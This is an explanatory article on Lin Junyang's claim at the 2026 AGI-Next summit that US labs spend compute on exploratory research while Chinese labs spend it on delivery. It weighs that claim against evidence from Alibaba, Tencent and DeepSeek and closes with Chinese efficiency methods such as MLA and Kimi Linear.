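# Do US AI labs spend compute on risky research while Chinese labs spend it on products?

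## What was said at the AGI-Next summit

AI companies have a limited amount of compute, the processing capacity of their specialised chips. They have to divide it between answering customers' requests, training their next products, and trying out methods that may never work. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, said that American and Chinese companies divide it very differently. He said American labs put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of AI, while existing commitments to others used up most of the compute on his own side.

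If he was right, the United States has an advantage in the search for the next AI breakthrough both because it has more chips and because it uses a larger share of them for that search. But his remark was a few sentences in a panel discussion, and it changed as people translated and summarised it.

### The panel and its last question

Lin was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged English translation of the talks and the panel that followed.

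Li Guangmi moderated the panel. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua, had convened the event, days after Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong. Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is known for his work on federated learning, a way for several organisations to train a model together without pooling their private data. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI employee who was now principal AI researcher at the Chinese internet company Tencent, joined remotely. Yang Zhilin, who runs the startup Moonshot AI, gave a talk earlier in the day but was not on the panel. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese lab, did not attend.

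Li's final question was how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years, and what would have to change first. Yao answered first and called the probability "quite high". Lin called the question dangerous because speakers at such an event are not supposed to be discouraging, but still expressed some doubt. Yang and Tang spoke last and were hopeful, but gave no number.

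He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times greater than "ours", and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, whereas on his side "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". He also asked whether scarcity might push Chinese teams to invent things that rich labs have no reason to attempt, and said young Chinese researchers were growing bolder. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20%, and added that this was already very optimistic given the long history behind the American lead.

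Lin gave the 20% figure after listing considerations that pointed in both directions, including the division of compute, so he did not calculate it from the compute gap. The figure is also his alone. Yao, the only panellist who had worked at OpenAI, did not say in his answer how OpenAI divides its chips. He named chip manufacturing as a possible bottleneck but put more weight on a shortage of people willing to make very risky bets, which a lab could face with any amount of compute.

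Tang briefly picked up Lin's point. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says that Lin is still tied up with delivery work and that the government might help give people like him more room for creative work. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), a freer translation, has Tang saying that compute is tied up in delivery. The two versions differ on whether Lin's time or Alibaba's compute is in short supply. Tang doesn't say in either version how Zhipu divides its own compute, so his remark shows sympathy with Lin's complaint but does little to corroborate it.

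### How the remark changed in the retelling

A third English version appears in *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), a transcript published by the Chinese financial news outlet Wallstreetcn in rough, nearly word-for-word English. There Lin says that "just the delivery may already occupy the vast majority of our computers". The literal translation is useful because it keeps a "may" that both smoother translations drop. Lin was estimating, possibly exaggerating for effect, and he gave no percentage.

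The three versions otherwise agree on the substance, and the larger changes are in the summaries. Wallstreetcn's introduction to the transcript condenses Lin's remarks into a contrast between the United States, which invests in "high-risk explorations", and China, which concentrates on delivery and "productization". Neither phrase is in Lin's answer. He did mention an American appetite for risk a few sentences later, but his example was wealthy people who backed early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. He came closest to calling rich labs' research risky when he said that they waste chips on training runs that turn out to be useless.

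The same introduction alters the numbers. It turns a gap of one to two orders of magnitude in total compute into "several orders of magnitude" more American investment in basic research, a much stronger claim that nobody on the panel made. It credits the 20% ceiling to several leading figures, though only Lin named a figure and Yao was openly optimistic. Li had asked about the world's leading company, but Wallstreetcn's summary presents the 20% as the chance that China leads a new paradigm (a new general way of making models more capable). These are different because a company could lead the world by perfecting methods that others discovered, which Yao thought Chinese firms were already good at.

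The Decoder's English-language article *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* put Lin's odds at "less than 20 percent", but all three transcripts have 20%, and they are better evidence.

One ambiguity comes from Lin's own wording. When he compares American compute with "ours", he seems to mean China's. When he says that delivery takes up most of "our" compute, he could mean China's, Alibaba's or his own team's, and he had direct knowledge only of the last two. Earlier that day he had described his team's tie to Alibaba Cloud, the group's computing rental business, as something special about Qwen. A lab with no cloud business behind it has fewer obligations to cloud customers. His remark is first-hand evidence about one unusual Chinese developer. He was speaking as an informed outsider about the other Chinese labs and OpenAI.

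### What "delivery" covers

All three translators chose the word "delivery". The usual Chinese business term for this is *jiaofu*, which means handing over finished work to whoever ordered it. Lin may have meant only inference compute, which runs finished models for users and customers, or he may also have meant the compute used to train the versions those customers ask for.

Geopolitechs' phrase "daily delivery" suggests the narrow reading, but neither of the other translations uses the word "daily", and Lin's other remarks at the summit suggest a broader one. In his talk he explained why Qwen comes in so many versions. Phone manufacturers had told his team that a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was too big for them and one with 1.8 billion too small, so the team made models of 3 to 4 billion. Users in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu, and Qwen3 now covers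 119 languages and dialects. Cloud customers need embedding models, which turn text into numbers that a search system can compare, and guardrail models, which screen out harmful content. On the panel, in Geopolitechs' translation, he added that his team can now often fix a business client's problem with a little extra training and merge the result back into the main model.

Meeting any of those requests uses compute for training before any customer uses the result. Lin led a team that builds models, and he contrasted delivery with "next-generation research", which puts all work on the current generation under delivery. The broad reading therefore looks more likely, though nothing he said rules out the narrow one. The choice of reading affects any attempt to check his claim against company figures.

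### Three ways to use compute

Running a finished model uses compute for every question a user types, and the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Lin mentioned with some pride that one of his team's coding models had once ranked second by usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models.

A second use of compute is developing products with methods that already work. For example, Tang said in his talk that after Zhipu released its model GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users asked it to write a complete, playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single sentence, and the results were full of bugs. In response, Zhipu's engineers collected many programming environments in which a computer can check whether code runs, and trained the model in them. This took skill and many chips, but nobody doubted that this kind of training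 improves coding. The final training run, which produces the released model, mostly belongs in this category too.

Exploration is research on methods that nobody yet knows will work. Yao's examples were long-term memory and continual learning, where researchers don't know how to proceed or whether success is possible. Much exploration happens on small models, because a failed experiment there uses little compute. Lin recalled that the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen began as an internal test model because his team could not run every experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model.

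Exploratory work becomes routine development once somebody has shown that a method works, and Yao said that Chinese teams can usually master a proven method within months. Some projects are both exploration and development. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin presented Kimi Linear, a new design for the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it. The project was risky because the architecture was unproven, but it was also an obvious way to make a product cheaper to run. Yang reported that the new design ran six to ten times faster than the standard one and performed better on long tasks.

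Company accounts do not follow these distinctions. An income statement normally puts the cost of running models for paying customers under cost of revenue, and groups experiments, data generation, abandoned models and final training runs under research and development. The compute in that second group can be called research compute, but it may include no exploratory work. Two companies could each report that half their compute goes to research and development, even if one of them is only training bigger versions of last year's model.

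Lin's word "delivery" is ambiguous, which makes this harder still. If it includes training models to order, part of it is recorded in the accounts as research and development. Alibaba could then report a large research share even if Lin is right that delivery leaves almost nothing for the next generation. If he meant only inference, a large research share would contradict him.

### The next paradigm

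Researchers use "paradigm" to mean a general method that keeps making models more capable as a company adds compute. The panel took two for granted. In pretraining, a model gains knowledge and language skill by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts problems, a computer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Yao gave a made-up but realistic example in which this second kind of training raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 10 to 80. He had in mind OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

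Li, the moderator, credited OpenAI with driving both shifts. He roughly estimated that pretraining had already yielded 70 to 80% of its gains and suggested that reinforcement learning had got perhaps 40 to 50% of the way. Tang saw reinforcement learning approaching a limit too. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, he says that the tasks a computer can check automatically, such as mathematics and programming, are running out, while a person still has to judge whether a web page looks good.

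Speakers repeatedly raised three candidates for the next paradigm. Continual learning would let a model keep learning after its release, whereas today's models stay largely fixed until the company retrains them. Memory would let a model carry what it learns about a person or a job between conversations. Lin found current attempts disappointing because a system that recalls past events and keeps using the user's name does not seem any smarter. Autonomous learning, which the speakers also called self-learning, would let a system improve through its own activity, without people choosing each lesson. The three ideas overlap a good deal. Tang added multimodality, which combines text, images and sound in one model, and was certain that a new paradigm would arrive in 2026.

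Yao expected autonomous learning to develop gradually and said it had already begun in narrow forms. As examples, he said that the coding tool Cursor was retraining every few hours on new user data and that Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. He also said nobody had agreed on what would count as proof, such as a system that makes money by trading or one that solves a scientific problem people could not. Asked which company was most likely to lead the next paradigm, he named OpenAI, though he said commercial work had somewhat weakened its taste for innovation.

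In Geopolitechs' version, Lin also says that reinforcement learning is still at an early stage and that nobody has yet given it all the compute it could use. If so, some of the "next-generation research" he attributed to American labs may consist of scaling up a method that already works rather than exploring new ones. Such research is expensive and may well produce the next generation of models.

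### Four statements to test

Lin's remark and the conclusion readers drew from it contain four statements, each of which could be true while the others are false.

1. **US labs devote a large share of their compute to exploration.** Lin said "next-generation research", which is vaguer, and accounts that lump exploration together with product development can only set an upper limit on the share.

2. **Chinese labs devote most of their compute to delivery.** Lin could vouch for this at Alibaba. Testing it elsewhere means looking at companies with different businesses, and keeping both readings of "delivery" in view.

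3. **Total US compute is 10 to 100 times the Chinese total.** This is the easiest of the four to check, and it could matter more than the shares. With thirty times the compute, the American side could give exploration only 5% and still spend one and a half times everything the Chinese side has.

4. **The difference in compute for exploration decides who leads the next paradigm.** Lin implied this without quite asserting it, and the rest of his answer cut against it, since he thought that scarcity might breed inventions of its own. Yao's diagnosis cuts against it from another direction: if Chinese labs mainly lack people who will gamble on an unproven idea, more chips would go to the same safe problems.

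## The view that scarce compute keeps Chinese labs from exploring

Lin described two differences between American and Chinese labs, in how much compute they have and in what they spend it on, and he left his listeners to connect them. The connection makes a fairly strong argument, which doesn't depend on Chinese researchers being less able or less brave:

1. A lab has to serve its customers first.
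2. Exploration gets whatever compute is left.
3. Customers' demands do not shrink to fit a lab's supply of chips, so a lab with few chips loses a larger share of them to delivery than a lab with many.
4. A lab that cannot explore can only follow the labs that can.

If all four are true, Chinese labs will trail as long as they are short of chips, however bold their researchers are. The shortage may also explain some of the caution Yao complained about, because a team with only enough compute for one experiment will probably choose one it expects to work.

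### Research as a remainder

The third premise is the least obvious, and a made-up example illustrates it. Suppose a small lab has 100 units of compute and must use 80 of them for delivery, which leaves 20 for research. A large lab has 1,000 units and must use 400 for delivery, which leaves 600. The large lab has ten times as much total compute but thirty times as much for research.

| Hypothetical case | Total | Owed to delivery | Left for research | Large lab's lead in research |
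|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | |
| Small lab | 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 times |
| Small lab doubles its total, delivery stays fixed | 200 | 80 | 120 | 5 times |
| Small lab doubles its total, delivery doubles too | 200 | 160 | 40 | 15 times |

If the small lab doubles its total compute and its delivery load stays at 80, its research compute grows sixfold, from 20 units to 120. If the delivery load doubles as well, research compute only doubles, and the lab still spends four fifths of its total on customers. The effect of extra chips on research depends heavily on whether demand grows along with supply. If the small lab instead loses 10 of its original 100 units while its delivery load stays at 80, it loses half its research compute.

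The large lab's lead grows from tenfold to thirtyfold only because it keeps 60% of its compute for research, three times the small lab's 20%. If the large lab also used 80% to serve customers, it would have 200 units left for research, and its lead would still be tenfold. The third premise is therefore a claim about demand, and it could be false. One reason to believe it is that users don't know or care how many chips a company owns. But the American labs also have enormous numbers of users to serve.

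The remainder also has to cover routine development. Suppose each lab needs 15 units to train its next product with known methods. The small lab then has 5 units for exploration and the large lab has 585, a 117-fold gap. This probably overstates the effect, since a large lab would usually train a bigger model, but keeping up with competitors does take a minimum amount of compute. Li, the moderator at AGI-Next, made a related point when he said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that model companies had been chasing general capabilities and may have given exploration less priority as a result.

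### Why delivery came first at Alibaba

Lin's team belonged to Tongyi Lab, whose head, Zhou Jingren, is also Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. A cloud company has to supply the computing capacity it has sold, and disappointed customers can move to a competitor. It can postpone an experiment without anyone outside the company noticing.

The company's revenue targets also push it away from exploratory research. In May 2026 Alibaba Cloud published a forecast by the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that annualised recurring revenue from models and applications would pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year. An experiment that might pay off in three years would not help meet those targets. Alibaba Cloud also said that more than 60% of the computing capacity on the group's self-designed chips already served outside customers, though that figure excludes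 chips Alibaba buys from others. KrASIA's *Has Alibaba’s AI bets started to meet the revenue test?* describes raising AI revenue as the company's top priority.

Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that Qwen's core team of slightly more than 100 people had released over 400 open models since 2023, ranging from 500 million to 235 billion parameters. Alibaba also launched the Qwen app in November 2025 and pushed hard for users over the Lunar New Year. It gives models away partly because companies that adopt them sometimes go on to buy its cloud services, so a phone-sized model can make business sense even if it teaches researchers very little. Lin said in his keynote that making one for the phone manufacturers was easy. Each small model uses little compute, and making so many may have taken up his team's time more than its chips.

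Lin resigned on 3 March 2026, and Alibaba called an emergency meeting the next day. According to Cheng, employees asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while internal teams didn't have enough. Zhou replied that the team had long worked with limited resources and blamed the disparity on several historical factors. This is good evidence for Lin's account, because colleagues made the same complaint directly to management and Zhou accepted that the disparity existed. It doesn't establish that delivery took "the vast majority" of the compute, since nobody at the meeting is reported to have given a figure.

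Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), which translates Chinese press reports, adds that the outside customers included startups building large models. Some of the compute Qwen went without may therefore have supported research at another Chinese lab. The first two premises could be true of Alibaba even if the problem is less severe for China as a whole.

### Other Chinese leaders on the shortage

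Many people in the industry agree that compute is short. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi's MiMo model team and Xia Lixue of the startup Infinigence shared a panel at the Zhongguancun Forum on 27 March 2026, which Trivium China summarized under the headline *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026). But a shortage can reduce sales as easily as research, so this agreement supports only Lin's premise that compute is scarce.

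Three weeks later, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that model developers and cloud providers were throttling services, rationing access and raising prices. According to an AI-generated digest that accompanies the article, Zhang Peng's explanation was that agents such as OpenClaw, which carry out long tasks on their own, need tens or hundreds of times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) for each task. If so, the delivery load in the example can grow much faster than any lab can add chips, even without new customers.

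Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is the source of the most sweeping statement about compute. In July 2026, what appear to be minutes of his May meeting with investors leaked. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports that Liang blamed compute for every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified them (Fortune, 2026). But Bloomberg also reported that DeepSeek paused a new round of fundraising partly because online accounts of Liang's comments had frustrated him, which suggests that the leak has some basis.

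Liang blames US restrictions on chip sales and lower Chinese investment. Unlike Lin, he doesn't complain that customers use up his research compute. DeepSeek has few chips and, by his account, treats commercial work as a sideline. He therefore supports the claim that Chinese labs have too little compute, but DeepSeek is a counterexample to the claim that customers have to come first.

### Whether a lab can put research first

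Tencent is another counterexample, at least for outside customers. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November 2025 that "we prioritize internal use" when AI chips are scarce (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). In May 2026 a Tencent executive said the cloud business had not actively leased out its AI chips and admitted that it was losing revenue and market share because of the shortage, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*. In August, Inven Global's *Tencent* (2026) reported that new AI servers were still going first to the company's own models and services.

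Someone who agrees with Lin can fairly answer that "internal use" includes chatbots, advertising and the other products of a very large internet company, and that Tencent's own product teams can be as demanding as outside customers. Lau's policy shows that a Chinese company can turn cloud customers away, but not that the chips go to exploratory research.

Labs can also limit what they sell. According to Caixin's digest, Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level in January 2026, and Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April. During the Spring Festival, the Qwen unit suspended non-essential operations to free compute for its models. So delivery commitments are less rigid than the first premise suggests. Defenders of the view would probably reply that these were emergency measures to keep a service running for remaining customers. The digest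 also doesn't report how much of the freed compute, if any, went to experiments on new methods.

American companies are short of compute too. In April 2026, according to the same digest, Anthropic stopped its Claude Code subscriptions from covering third-party tools like OpenClaw because of their heavy usage. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers at the leading maker of AI chips are also short of them. But labs that are all short of compute can still have very different amounts of it. Researchers with 600 units and researchers with 20 can both want more, but the first group can run thirty times as many experiments.

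DeepSeek has gone furthest in protecting research. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on the leaked minutes, says the company considered closing its consumer products in 2025 and deliberately left many products unimproved. It tries to keep assigned work below half of each employee's time. Employees spend the rest on projects they choose, as long as compute is available. That condition gives Lin's view some support, because researchers with time for their own projects may still lack the chips to run them.

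DeepSeek could also neglect its customers for longer than most labs because Liang had made a fortune from a hedge fund. By Zhang's account, he put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. A manager inside Alibaba cannot choose to neglect customers in this way. The first premise does not hold for all labs, but it fits a team whose parent company wants revenue this year fairly well.

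### Whether delivery pays for research

The example overstates the loss from delivery because it leaves out what customers pay. If the small lab's 80 units of delivery earn enough to buy another 40 units, it will have 140 units next year. Serving the same customers would still take 80, so research compute would triple from 20 to 60. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that published an English version of part of the minutes, reports that Liang told investors a few hundred million dollars of business revenue in 2026 would give DeepSeek a commercial base, and that net profit might not be far off. If revenue buys compute in this way, a lab that turned customers away to protect this year's research would have less compute for research later.

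The strongest objection to the claim that product sales pay for research is that Chinese companies cannot always buy the chips they want, even when they have the money. Tencent spent about 79 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, and Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026) reports that this fell short of its plans because it couldn't get enough advanced chips. Price cuts also reduce the money available for research. KrASIA reports that AI cloud services earn gross margins of 60 to 80%, but that a price war is under way and DeepSeek offered a temporary 75% discount on its V4 model. American labs also earn money from customers, and they can spend it on the best chips. Even if selling products pays for research in both countries, it probably pays for more of it in the United States.

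This reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, because Tencent can now find hardware to spend its money on. Inven Global puts Tencent's capital spending at 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, about two thirds of what it spent in all of 2025. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, and the new servers may be taken up by serving new users.

### Liang's denial that exploration needs many chips

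The minutes also contain the most direct challenge to Lin's view. An investor asked Liang how a lab should divide its resources between continual learning, which nobody has solved, and coding agents, where the route is much clearer. In The Low Down's version, he answers that exploratory research "doesn't burn cards", meaning AI chips. He says it needs very few chips, but it does need ideas from many people who keep the problem in mind. He compares it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into, and concludes that there is "nothing to allocate".

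If Liang is right, the amount of compute left for research hardly matters. Twenty units would be plenty, and five might be too. A lab could use nearly all its compute to serve customers and still find the next paradigm, provided its researchers had time to think.

Lin's side has a good answer, and some of it comes from Liang. Coming up with an idea takes little compute, but testing it in a large model takes a lot. According to the minutes, Liang said that tuning and releasing models does take resources, and that a shortage of compute gives Chinese researchers fewer chances to experiment. Zhang reports his estimate that the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters at a time, against tens of billions in the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute, so it could not confirm the value of a method whose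 benefits appear only at that scale.

Liang told the same investors that DeepSeek had many promising ideas for continual learning but had not made any of them work. He said no one else in the world had either, including the labs with far more chips. His experience so far doesn't settle whether ideas or compute are harder to come by.

Universities could also do some of the exploring. Tang said at AGI-Next that Chinese universities had recently gone from almost no AI chips to perhaps a tenth of what industry has, and that many professors had begun research on large models. Companies too busy to explore could then use the professors' ideas. But academics usually publish, so American labs can read the same papers and test the ideas on far more chips.

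## Two rival views: risk appetite, and scarcity as a spur

Lin thought a shortage of chips was a major handicap for Chinese research. On the same panel, Yao said he thought Chinese labs were short of people willing to work on problems that may have no solution, and that more chips alone would not produce them. Lin and Tang also suggested that a shortage can help. Researchers who don't have enough chips for the usual methods have to find methods that use less compute, and one of these might be the next paradigm.

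### Yao's reasons for Chinese caution

Yao expected Chinese teams to master any proven method quickly, so his complaint wasn't about ability. In ChinaTalk's translation, he blames the preference for safe problems on the economy, the business environment and culture, and some of his more specific reasons have little to do with courage.

Money is one of them. Yao said that American businesses are more willing to pay for software than Chinese ones. He imagined an American employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. The best model costs perhaps $200 a month and completes eight or nine of them, while a weaker one costs $20 or $50 and completes five or six. The employee doesn't know which tasks the weaker model will get wrong and has to spend extra effort checking its work, so the expensive model is worth the price. In such a market, a small lead in quality earns a lot. Most consumers,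 by contrast, use a chatbot as a better search engine and can't tell this year's model from last year's. A Chinese lab that depends on consumers may earn little from a breakthrough, so avoiding risky research could be a sound business decision. Yao listed weak demand separately from risk-taking, but the two are hard to distinguish.

He also thought Chinese labs pay too much attention to leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Improving a proven method can raise a score quickly, while research on self-learning may not raise one at all because, Yao said, nobody has agreed on how to test for it. He praised DeepSeek for caring less about scores than about what is right to build and how a model feels to use.

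His last reason was that China has had less time to develop a shared understanding of this work, which he said OpenAI started in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023. Those dates are rough, since Lin was already working on large models in 2021. Tang's group at Tsinghua had started even earlier, with the kind of gamble Yao finds scarce. Tang said that in 2019 it paused its work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two fields in which it was doing well internationally, and moved everyone to large models.

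The leaked DeepSeek minutes offer better support for the late start. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says that American labs are ahead in high-quality labelled data because they began earlier and had more money and chips. He says Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He thinks they could largely close the gap within a year, and that more money or chips would not speed this up. If he is right, part of the American lead comes from experience and will shrink even if chip supply and national character stay the same.

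When asked about research culture, however, Yao said that American labs may differ more from one another than from Chinese labs, and that labs within China vary just as much. This was his impression from working in a few places. If it is accurate, appetite for risk depends mainly on the company and its managers, and "China lacks risk-takers" is too broad.

Yao worried about who would make the original discoveries. He still rated China's chances highly because its firms had repeatedly copied a discovery and then improved on it, as in manufacturing and electric vehicles.

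### Tang's case for giving researchers time

Tang accepted that Chinese research lags, especially in company labs, but he disagreed with Yao about the researchers. He said China now has a group of clever young researchers, including Lin and Yao, who dare to do very risky things, but they need more time away from delivery work. He thought the wider environment, including competition between large and small firms, might already be improving, but he proposed no specific government policy.

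DeepSeek applies the same idea more concretely. According to ChinaTalk's account of the minutes, the company tries to keep at least half of working hours free for projects researchers choose themselves, and it rarely has them work overtime. Liang reasons that good ideas come from idle curiosity, which people under constant pressure don't have. He turns down projects unrelated to the company's main goal to protect the researchers' time. A manager could adopt these practices without buying more chips, though the company would have to accept worse products in the meantime.

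Li, the moderator, closed the panel by asking for both remedies. He wanted young researchers to have more compute for three to five years, hoping China would produce three to five people like OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

### Liang's earlier version of the argument

Liang had made Yao's argument eighteen months before the summit, in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He said that people often described Chinese AI as one or two years behind, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He argued that China would always be a follower unless that changed.

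Liang thought Chinese technology companies had spent thirty years waiting for better hardware and software to arrive from the West and then making money from applications. When ChatGPT appeared, investors and large companies in China decided the gap was too wide and concentrated on applications again. Liang denied that money was the obstacle, since ByteDance and Tencent earn large profits. He said Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for original work.

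DeepSeek's own example was multi-head latent attention, or MLA, which makes a model use less memory. A young researcher thought of it after reviewing how others had modified the same part of the model. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. An AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the decision stage for lack of confidence.

Later in the interview, however, Liang said, in answer to a question about fundraising, that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. This is compatible with his earlier statement, because a company needs confidence to begin an original project and soon wants more chips once it has begun. In the 2026 minutes he also complained about a shortage of compute, but he attributed the gap in labelled data mainly to a late start.

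### Whether scarce compute causes the caution

A failed experiment uses up a larger share of a small lab's compute, so Chinese caution may be a consequence of the chip shortage. In the earlier example, a small lab has 20 units of compute for research and a large lab has 600. Suppose that each test of a risky idea uses 20 units and has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others. The small lab can run one test, which has a 95% chance of failing. The large lab can run thirty, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Even if the managers of the two labs were equally willing to take risks, the small lab would be far more likely to use up a year's research compute without a success, so its manager might reasonably choose a safer project.

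In the example, testing a risky idea takes a lot of compute, which isn't always the case. Liang said exploratory research needs few chips, and Lin's team ran experiments on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. We can therefore compare the two explanations by checking whether Chinese labs take on risky ideas that need little compute. If they pursue plenty of these and avoid only the ones that need a lot, scarcity is probably the cause. If they avoid both kinds, scarcity cannot be the main reason.

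The timing gives Yao's view some support. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, long after the habit Liang described had formed. A shortage of AI chips could not have started that habit, though it could keep the habit going.

A comparison among Chinese companies cannot show whether confidence or spare chips mattered more to MLA, because DeepSeek had both. Some of the evidence seems to favour Yao. In 2024, Waves described DeepSeek as the only company outside the technology giants with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The giants were at least as well supplied, yet Waves said that most Chinese companies copied the design of Llama, Meta's open model. But DeepSeek also had many chips for its size. Dylan Patel, an outside analyst, guessed that it could use more than 50,000 newer chips, and Liang said anyone on the team could use the training cluster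 without approval.

Following one lab as its chip supply grows would provide better evidence. Tencent is a good candidate because it began buying much more hardware in 2026 and employs Yao. If its researchers move on to riskier problems, that would fit the scarcity explanation, although Yao's influence would make the result harder to interpret. The most direct evidence would be a list of the experiments a lab turned down, with the reason for each, but labs do not normally publish such lists.

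### Why scarcity might help

Lin argued that rich labs have little incentive to save compute, while poor ones have to improve the algorithm and the infrastructure together, adjusting a model's mathematics to suit the hardware and software that run it, and vice versa. Liang made the same argument to investors. He said American labs don't learn to keep costs down because they don't have to, so Chinese companies may have a lasting advantage there.

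Tang argued instead that innovation appears when an industry has invested enormously and efficiency becomes the bottleneck. A company might expand its training data from 30 terabytes to 100, spend one or two billion and get very little in return. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of investment, and expected that improving it would lead to a breakthrough. But diminishing returns matter most where spending is highest, so if Tang is right, the American labs will have the strongest reason to look for a new method and the most compute to test it with.

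The claim that scarcity produces efficiency has a further problem, which is that Chinese labs were already short of chips when Liang judged them inefficient. In the 2024 interview he estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice as much computing power as the world's best because of weaker model design and training, and that learning less from their data doubled this to four times as much. By 2026 he believed China had the advantage on cost. Scarcity may have driven the improvement, but so may two more years of practice. American labs are short of chips too, as Anthropic's limits on heavy users showed, so they also have a motive to economise, even if they publish less about how they do it.

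### How DeepSeek cut the cost of long texts

The best-documented Chinese savings concern attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. Nearly all large language models use a design called the Transformer, which computes two lists of numbers for every token it reads, a key for matching and a value that carries information. To write the next token, the model compares a third list, the query, with every earlier key and blends the values whose keys match best. It keeps the keys and values in the KV cache. After a million tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons in every layer, and the cache takes up a lot of memory.

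MLA stores the keys and values in a compressed form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a further step, compressed sparse attention, which works like this:

1. The model merges the cache entries of each group of *m* neighbouring tokens into one entry. The merged entry is a weighted average, and the model learns in training how to set the weights.
2. A small module called the lightning indexer gives every merged entry a score for its relevance to the current token.
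3. The model keeps the *k* entries with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
4. It performs full attention on those *k* entries, together with uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens.

The indexer's score for entry *s* at token *t* is $I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,h}\cdot K_s)$. $K_s$ is a compact key for the merged entry, and each $q_{t,h}$ is one of several small queries. ReLU turns negative results into zero, and the weights $w_{t,h}$ set how much each query counts.

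With made-up values of 10 for *m* and 1,000 for *k*, a text of a million tokens shrinks to 100,000 entries, and the compute-heavy step handles only 1,000 of them. The indexer still has to score all 100,000, but its calculations take much less compute. In alternate layers, DeepSeek-V4 uses a cruder method that merges far more tokens into each entry and then attends to all the entries.

DeepSeek's next model went further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that several layers now share one cache, which the model stores in four-bit numbers. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, so a million tokens would take roughly 390 gigabytes. The new model also uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which suits agents because they read far more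 than they write. The savings carry the risk that the indexer overlooks the entry that matters and the model answers without it. DeepSeek acknowledges that such errors could occur in situations it has not tested.

### Moonshot's fixed-size memory

Kimi Linear, the Moonshot design that Yang Zhilin presented at the summit, replaces the growing cache in most of its layers with fixed-size tables. When a new token arrives, each of these layers looks up the value its table currently gives for the token's key and adds the difference between that and the token's actual value. If the table gives 7 and the new value is 10, the layer adds 3. Older contents fade at a different rate in each row of the table, so the model can keep some information much longer than the rest.

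A fixed-size table can't hold a long text exactly, so Moonshot keeps ordinary attention in some layers. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this hybrid with a full-attention model trained with the same recipe, and the hybrid did better on every type of task tested. Both models used DeepSeek's MLA for ordinary attention, so Moonshot was building on a rival's published work.

Another developer has since adopted the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three of Moonshot's layers for every layer of full attention. In trials on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, Moonshot's layer improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points over Gated DeltaNet, the earlier design it extends. Lin's team chose Gated DeltaNet for Qwen3-Next, so Qwen had been able to try some unusual designs despite its delivery work.

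| Method | Reported result | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA, 2024 | 5–13% of the memory | Standard attention | ChinaTalk |
| Kimi Linear, 2025 | Up to 75% less cache and 6 times faster writing, at 1 million tokens | Same type of model with full attention | Zhang and colleagues |
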